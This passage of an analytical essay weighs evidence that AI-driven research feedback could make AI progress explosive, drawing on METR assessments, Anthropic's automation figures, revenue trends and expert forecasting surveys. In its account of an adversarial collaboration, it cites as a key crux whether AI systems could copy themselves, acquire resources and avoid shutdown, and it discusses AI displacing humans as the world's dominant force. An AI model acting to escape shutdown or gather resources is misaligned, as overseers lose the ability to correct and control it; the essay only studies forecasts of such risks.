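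We can estimate a Bayes factor from this if we assume that each doubling of software adds the same amount to the index and that a doubling took eight months at the start of 2025. In the 1.3 years between the midpoints of the two periods, X predicts two doublings, which should make progress only 1.15 times as fast. A steeper explosion, with β = 0.39, predicts a ratio of about 1.9. The table compares these accounts with E, assuming the same relative error for both of METR's ratios.

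| Account | Ratio it predicts | Bayes factor against E if METR measures 1.9 | If METR measures 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, steady growth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X, β = 0.1 | 1.15 | 23 | 4.3 |
| Steep explosion, β = 0.39 | 1.9 | 3,400 | 1.9 |
| One change of pace, of the size that fits best | any | 3,400 | 9.3 |

The higher ratio is strong evidence against steady growth. It is also evidence against X, because the pace rose far more in a year than mild feedback would allow. It fits a steep explosion and a single change of pace equally well. Epoch AI's method for detecting accelerations cannot distinguish these two either, because it looks for one breakpoint. Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration might be continuous.

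*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers another reading of the chart in METR's assessment. It adds a one-off jump at the arrival of Mythos, a larger family of Claude models. METR had argued against a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fit the data quite well. The lasting acceleration is smaller in this version.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If the attribution to AI is right, feedback is already speeding up AI progress. But feedback with r below 1 can also speed up progress temporarily, so a large contribution from AI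 does not show that the feedback is explosive.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so an observer like Ben has to decide how far to trust METR's judgment.

### AI's share of AI research

Some companies report how much of their research AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the work on its models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published the totals but not the list of tasks or the individual ratings.

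A rise from under 1% to 26% in half a year is much more probable if AI can automate research than if it cannot, but E and X both assume that it can. They differ over β, which could be zero or negative even if AI led all of the research, as long as ideas got harder to find quickly enough. The share also cannot exceed 100%, so its growth must slow down even in an explosion.

The share doesn't even measure the current speed-up. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be higher, because AI can also speed up work that people still lead, or lower, because people have to check Claude's work.

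Other reports suggest a much larger speed-up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers must work if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments doesn't increase, labor has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

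Cotra adds that the speed-up must keep growing just to sustain the new pace, since each improvement takes more work than the last. AI can therefore have a large effect without β being positive. For example, β is zero if automated labor keeps doubling while the pace of progress stays at twice its old level. To estimate β, an observer would need to measure both the research input and the pace repeatedly, and allow for any change in computing power.

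The individual indicators are rough as well. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, but notes that others at METR disagree. METR (2026), reviewing an Anthropic risk report from February, found that a staff survey provided little evidence because its sample was small, its questions were coarse and people find it difficult to judge such speed-ups.

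A test of research judgment comes closer to the work that people still do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude and a human researcher each proposed the next step at difficult points in real projects. Claude did at least as well as the human 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This test also measures ability, and it does not show how much extra progress better choices bring.

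### Acceleration in the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests of whether a singularity was approaching and applied them to data on the whole economy. They included whether productivity growth was accelerating and whether capital's share of income was growing. Most of the tests came out negative, and the trends that did point towards a singularity were slow enough to put it about a century or more away.

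These results should hardly affect Ben's probability for X. Nordhaus's data come from before AI did much research, and software can go through many doublings before the effects appear in national accounts. Over that period X and E predict nearly the same economic growth.

The revenue of AI companies responds sooner. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Todd attributes this apparently superexponential growth largely to Anthropic's rising share of the total, since its revenue had been growing about tenfold per year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If one company grows 3.5-fold every year and another, with a tenth of the total revenue, grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in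 the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, though neither company's growth rate changes. Any total that combines a large, slow-growing series with a small, fast-growing one behaves like this for a time, including a measure of AI progress that averages over many abilities.

### What the data do to a prior of one in a million

METR's assessment of Anthropic has the largest Bayes factors of these data, so it is the most likely to change Ben's opinion. The next table shows what his probabilities would be after he saw it, if he started with a probability of one in a million for an explosive hypothesis. In the last two rows, he also starts with a probability of 1% for a single change of pace.

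| What Ben considers besides E | His explosive hypothesis | Its probability if METR measures 1.9 | If METR measures 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | β = 0.1 | one in 44,000 | one in 230,000 |
| nothing | β = 0.39 | one in 300 | one in 530,000 |
| a single change of pace | β = 0.1 | one in 1.5 million | one in 250,000 |
| a single change of pace | β = 0.39 | one in 10,000 | one in 580,000 |

Ben stays far from even odds in every case. If he allows for a change of pace, the higher ratio slightly lowers his probability for X, because a change of pace explains the data much better. The table also favors the change of pace because its size is chosen after seeing the data. The estimates of r would add a factor of 13 at most, and the trend data up to 2025 a factor of about three, but Ben should not multiply these factors together, because several rely on the same models and tests.

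Another year of data could have a much larger effect if the feedback is steep. By the same calculation, β = 0.39 implies that progress in April 2027 will be almost three times as fast as in April 2026, whereas a single change of pace implies that it will be no faster. If progress sped up that much and METR could measure the new ratio as precisely as the old one, the year would supply about 22 nats of evidence. Ben would need only about nine to overcome the remaining odds of 10,000 to 1. With β = 0.1, progress would be 13% faster, and the year would supply about 0.3 nats.

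Measurements that precise will be hard to get. Anthropic's tests are increasingly saturated, and according to the full title of METR's November update, the relevant abilities "are getting harder to measure". Steep feedback would add to the difficulty, because models would saturate each new set of tasks faster than the last.

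## What experts have forecast and whether they moved

Someone who started at one in a million would still be far from even odds after seeing the published data, so it matters how many people start there. Expert surveys ask about intelligence explosions, sudden accelerations, dates and catastrophes rather than about β, so they give only indirect evidence of how many people think like Ann or like Ben.

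### How many people rule out explosive feedback

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about the argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Respondents chose one of five bands for how likely the argument is to be broadly correct. In 2016, 26% chose the lowest band, 0–20%, and 29% chose one of the two highest, which start at 61%. In 2023 the shares were 23% and 29%. The two samples were mostly different people, so we can't tell from these figures whether anyone changed their mind, but opinion was almost as divided after seven years of rapid progress. At most about a quarter of researchers could have held a prior like Ben's, and the true share is probably much smaller, since someone who gave the argument a 15% chance would also have chosen the lowest band.

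Interviews suggest that AI researchers often doubt explosive AI feedback but rarely dismiss it outright. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement by AI, although 16 of the transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, such as whether computing power or data would limit it. The interviewers invited 182 people, some of whom they found through publications on the subject, so the sample may leave out researchers who consider the idea absurd.

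The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI "faster and better than the last time, resulting in exponential growth". The first half describes X, but the second half, taken literally, describes E. An interviewee could therefore have accepted that an intelligence explosion was possible without giving any probability to a β above zero.

In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) surveyed 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. They estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress as growth in effective compute, which combines additional computing power with better algorithms. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster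 gave it 8%.

Someone could give an answer near zero without sharing Ben's prior. Under X, the doubling time takes 6.7 years to fall to a third of its starting value, so even someone certain of X would have had good reason to doubt a threefold acceleration before 2029. With β = 0.39, the same fall takes less than two years. The pace could also triple without explosive feedback, for example through a burst of spending.

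Small differences in wording can change what an answer means. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Its *Introducing LEAP* originally presented 23% as the probability experts gave to rapid AI progress by 2030. As titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, panelists had estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of events in 2030. Ben could answer 23% if he expected almost a quarter of his colleagues to choose "rapid" mistakenly. The institute corrected its text.

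In the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. A possible explanation is that company researchers have better evidence. One company researcher described seeing argument after argument against rapid progress fail over the years. If so, the two groups do not share data, and the merging theorems give no reason to expect them to agree.

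Selection and social pressure could produce the same pattern. Interviewees said that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, that companies have investors to impress, and that academics who raise the subject risk ridicule. But some professors, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, joined employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in signing the paper by Chan and colleagues, which treats an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility.

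### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether argument could bring groups that disagreed closer together. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months in 2022. They forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes, and the organizers rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports large disagreements and minimal convergence.

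The median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts' median odds were about eight times the superforecasters', a difference of 2.1 nats in log odds. The two groups often agreed about the next few years but disagreed about the distant future, as two people can when their forecasts merge only weakly.

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had performed about equally well overall and that both had underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but one did in 2025.

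This record gives little reason to trust one group's long-range forecasts over the other's. It is also weak evidence about β, because a single date cannot show whether progress sped up or was always faster than the forecasters thought.

### The adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller, more intensive exchange, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The organizers chose skeptics who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament; nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well.

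Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met members of the other group in video calls, where they had to summarize one another's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They forecast the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

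The table below shows the changes in their medians in log-odds. For comparison, it includes METR's pilot study, whose participants also said what they would believe if AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects.

| Group | Forecast | What changed | Median before | Median after | Change in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | catastrophe by 2100 | eight weeks of discussion | 0.10% | 0.12% | +0.18 |
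| Concerned | catastrophe by 2100 | eight weeks of discussion | 25% | 20% | −0.29 |
| Superforecasters | threefold acceleration | supposed success on month-long projects | 8% | 18% | +0.93 |
| Experts | threefold acceleration | supposed success on month-long projects | 20% | 20.5% | +0.03 |

The concerned group's median odds were 333 times the skeptics' before the discussions and 208 times afterwards. Little of this small convergence came from the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited how governments and the public had begun responding to AI after GPT-4's release. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. The skeptics' average forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, although their median rose.

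The hypothetical research success moved the median superforecaster's forecast five times as far as the discussions moved the median skeptic's, and it nearly closed the gap with the experts. The comparison is rough because the people and the questions differed. Forecasters may also update less than they said they would when the evidence arrives.

At least one skeptic had a prior like the near-zero Ben's, though for catastrophe rather than explosive feedback. The lowest forecast was one in a billion at the start and one in a million (0.0001%) at the end. One skeptic's forecast rose only because it corrected a typo, which may account for this apparent change of 6.9 nats. At such small probabilities, one misplaced zero changes the log-odds by 2.3 nats, more than twelve times as much as the skeptics' median moved. Answers of 0% are also hard to interpret, because they may be rounded.

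#### Why the groups stayed apart

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations. They found moderate evidence against one of them, that the groups had not engaged with or understood each other, because both groups could summarize the opposing arguments well.

Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. Participants and organizers collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's forecasts. Most would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5.

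That figure is an average over both possible answers, and a surprising answer could have a much larger effect. To show how informative the better questions were, the study describes a skeptic who gives catastrophe a 1% chance and a certain finding a 20% chance. The finding would raise the skeptic's forecast of catastrophe to 3.4%, a Bayes factor of about 3.5, and its absence would lower the forecast to 0.4%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two forecasts average 1%, because Bayesians can never expect evidence to move them in a particular direction.

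The two groups disagreed much more about the longer term. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics therefore expected several centuries to pass between AI outperforming people at most cognitive work and AI becoming the dominant force in the world. Such a delay is hard to reconcile with strongly explosive feedback, although the skeptics may have been thinking mainly of physical and political obstacles.

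The median forecasts were 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including mass death and very low well-being. The gap was only 0.4 nats. Much of the two groups' apparent disagreement about whether AI would do great harm was about timing.

The groups also had different general outlooks. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants trusted such arguments more, and pointed out that the arrival of more intelligent species had often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* suggested that this difference might come from the subject rather than from temperament, because people who predict a break with history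 cannot rely on historical frequencies and have to use theory.

Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. This can be reasonable, because a trusted colleague may have seen new evidence. But if several people defer to the same colleague, anyone who treats them as independent witnesses counts that colleague's evidence several times. Forecasts could converge through such deference without the data having persuaded most of the forecasters.

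Few scientists who enter adversarial collaborations report a simple change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, which covers collaborations across many subjects, about 34% of answers described some updating, 24% described none and 41% described it as complicated. Many participants learned more about when each theory holds. The AI skeptics could not learn as much this way, because no experiments could be run on the catastrophe they were forecasting.

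### The same people asked again

LEAP is a better test of whether data change people's forecasts, because the same panelists answer the same questions at different times. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

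The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from two rounds, including those of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both.

| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Perhaps the public followed the news less closely or trusted it less. About 74% of individual participants stayed within one level of their first answer. Of the rest, 15% of all participants moved up by more than a level and 11% moved down by more than a level.

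These averages are levels on a scale, not probabilities, so they cannot be converted to log-odds. They are also weak evidence about β, because AI could become as important as agriculture by 2040 through steady exponential growth, and explosive feedback could begin too late to affect AI's importance by then.

Another wave of the panel dealt with AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes questions from late 2025 meant to shed light on whether AI could cause an explosion by improving AI. Panelists forecast test scores, hiring, company valuations and data centers, but did not give a probability for the explosion.

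The median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 reached 33%. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five.

The next year brought a similar surprise. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took people an hour and a half. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

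Repeated surprises in the same direction show that the forecasters were too cautious, but not that growth was superexponential. A forecaster who always expects progress to slow down will underestimate steady exponential growth every time. To distinguish this bias from acceleration, we would need to know whether the errors grew after forecasters had adjusted to the recent pace.

By 2026 superforecasters had come to expect some milestones slightly sooner than experts did. They expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. Forecasts of disaster remained low where panelists assumed slow progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid.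 The difference between the two is 1.7 nats in log-odds, so the forecast depends heavily on the assumed pace of progress.

### Changes of mind in public

Forecasters sometimes explain publicly why they changed their forecasts, but few of these accounts concern β. Ajeya Cotra, for example, wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* after AI systems' time horizons were longer than expected. Such a post is evidence that data can change an attentive forecaster's mind, but not good evidence of how many people change theirs, because those who do have more reason to write about it than those who don't.

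The best-known public debate was between people who already took rapid growth seriously. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes a 2021 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a sudden leap in AI capabilities, and Paul Christiano, who expected a more gradual rise. Christiano predicted that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

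Christiano's gradual scenario is itself superexponential. If output followed the growth law, his prediction would hold for any β up to 2, at which each doubling takes a quarter as long as the last. So no participant in this debate would agree with Ben. They disagreed about how steep the acceleration would be and whether it would have visible early stages.

They also argued at length about precedents. Yudkowsky compared AI to nuclear weapons and to the evolution of humans from apes, and Christiano compared it to the Industrial Revolution and to chess programs. Christiano argued that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to do science, whereas companies would be working directly to make AI useful. This argument contained no new data, but the blog's author, Scott Alexander, wrote that it had persuaded him to give the comparison with apes less weight.

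When asked what would change their minds, researchers usually name AI abilities. The question is discussed in 22 of the 25 transcripts of interviews by Field and colleagues. Answers included writing ten thousand lines of correct code, completing tasks that take a person 40 hours, succeeding in mathematics competitions, and increasing researchers' productivity tenfold. AI had won an Olympiad gold medal by the time the study appeared, and the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report would exceed the tenfold productivity milestone.

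But AI systems could pass all of them under either E or X, so passing should persuade only people whose doubt is about whether AI can do research.

### Disagreements that are not about data

Some disagreements about the future of AI have little to do with measurements. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) distinguish "transformationalists", who expect advanced AI to change society profoundly, from "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. They trace the dispute to three questions: whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead people can sensibly predict technology, and what shape technological change takes over the long run.

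People's answers to these questions affect how they interpret a measurement. If Ann thinks technology has been accelerating throughout history, she will see a run of short doublings as more of the same. If Ben thinks every technology eventually levels off, he will see it as the steep part of an S-curve. As in the earlier calculations with rival explanations, only data that are more likely under one account than the other can help decide between them.

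Other disputes are about definitions or values. *Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI risk on a popular podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. People could agree on doubling times and still disagree about whether a tenfold acceleration counts as an explosion, or whether it would be worth the danger.

Some people who expect AI to transform humanity are also certain of their view. Fisher and Severini call the view that AI will inevitably transform humanity "strong transformationalism" and distinguish it from the weaker view that this is likely. A forerunner, the historian Henry Adams, extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted in 1909 that progress would become practically infinite by 2025 at the latest.

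The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a more recent example, argues that each technology follows an S-curve but that a steeper one always takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Kurzweil's law is closer to E than to X, although he expects it to produce superhuman intelligence. No plateau can count decisively against the law, because the next S-curve might be about to begin. Someone certain of the law would be as hard to persuade with a record of slowing progress as the dogmatic Ben is with a record of explosive growth.
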